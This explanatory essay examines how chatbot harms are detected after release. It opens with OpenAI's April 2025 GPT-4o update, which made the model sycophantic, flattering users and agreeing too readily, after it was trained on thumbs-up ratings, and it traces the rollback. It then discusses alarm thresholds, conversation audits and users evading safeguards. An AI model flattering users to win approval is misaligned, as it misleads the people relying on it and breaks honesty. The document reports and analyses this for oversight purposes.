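In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

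Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update in a comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. From the start of the release, OpenAI took about three days to make the first change and about five to complete the rollback.

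OpenAI responded quickly because the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations and it did not have to wait for anyone to come to harm. The comparison before the release had not revealed the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger comparison would have measured their approval more precisely but would still not have revealed the problem. OpenAI later said it would block a release over behaviour problems even when such comparisons looked good.

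### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's account of the rollback gives no numerical threshold for stopping a release. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate for suicidal planning or intent could serve as a baseline, but it is a single figure. Neither publication discloses how much the rate normally varies from week to week, how large a rise would trigger an alarm, how many false alarms the company accepts or how soon someone must act.

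Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how long a doubling of serious harm would go unnoticed, as they can for the American vaccine monitors, who published their statistical threshold and expected detection times. Reporting laws don't make this calculation possible, because their deadlines depend on when a company's own alarms detect the harm.

### What the logs leave out

Audits require someone to read private conversations. At a harm rate of 0.20%, reviewers conducting a random audit of 8,000 conversations would read about 7,984 harmless ones to find about 16 harmful ones. The developer can reduce the number read by auditing a larger share of flagged conversations than of unflagged ones. In the earlier example, the classifier flags 300 of 100,000 conversations. Reading all 300 and a random 2,000 of the rest would give about the same precision as the random audit of 8,000, if the developer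 weights the two groups correctly. Reading only the flagged conversations would protect privacy further, but the developer would not find the harmful conversations that the classifier misses.

Some harm leaves no trace in a conversation. A user may ask ordinary questions and harm themselves a week later. If the whole rise in risk came from such conversations, the number of flags would stay about the same and auditors would find nothing unusual. Detecting the rise would take user surveys or outside records, such as the insurance data that French researchers used to study Levothyrox. Linking conversations to health records would intrude on users' privacy much more than reading a sample of conversations.

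Users may also change their behaviour after a developer adds a safeguard. If a chatbot starts to end conversations about self-harm, some users will reword their messages and others will move to a different chatbot. Flags then fall even if harm does not. A staged release can measure the safeguard's effect, but only if the developer follows everyone assigned to each group, including those who leave. Suppose 40 people in each group come to harm, but 20 of the 40 in the safeguard group had already switched to another chatbot. The developer's data would show 20 cases of harm in that group instead of 40, although the safeguard had protected nobody.
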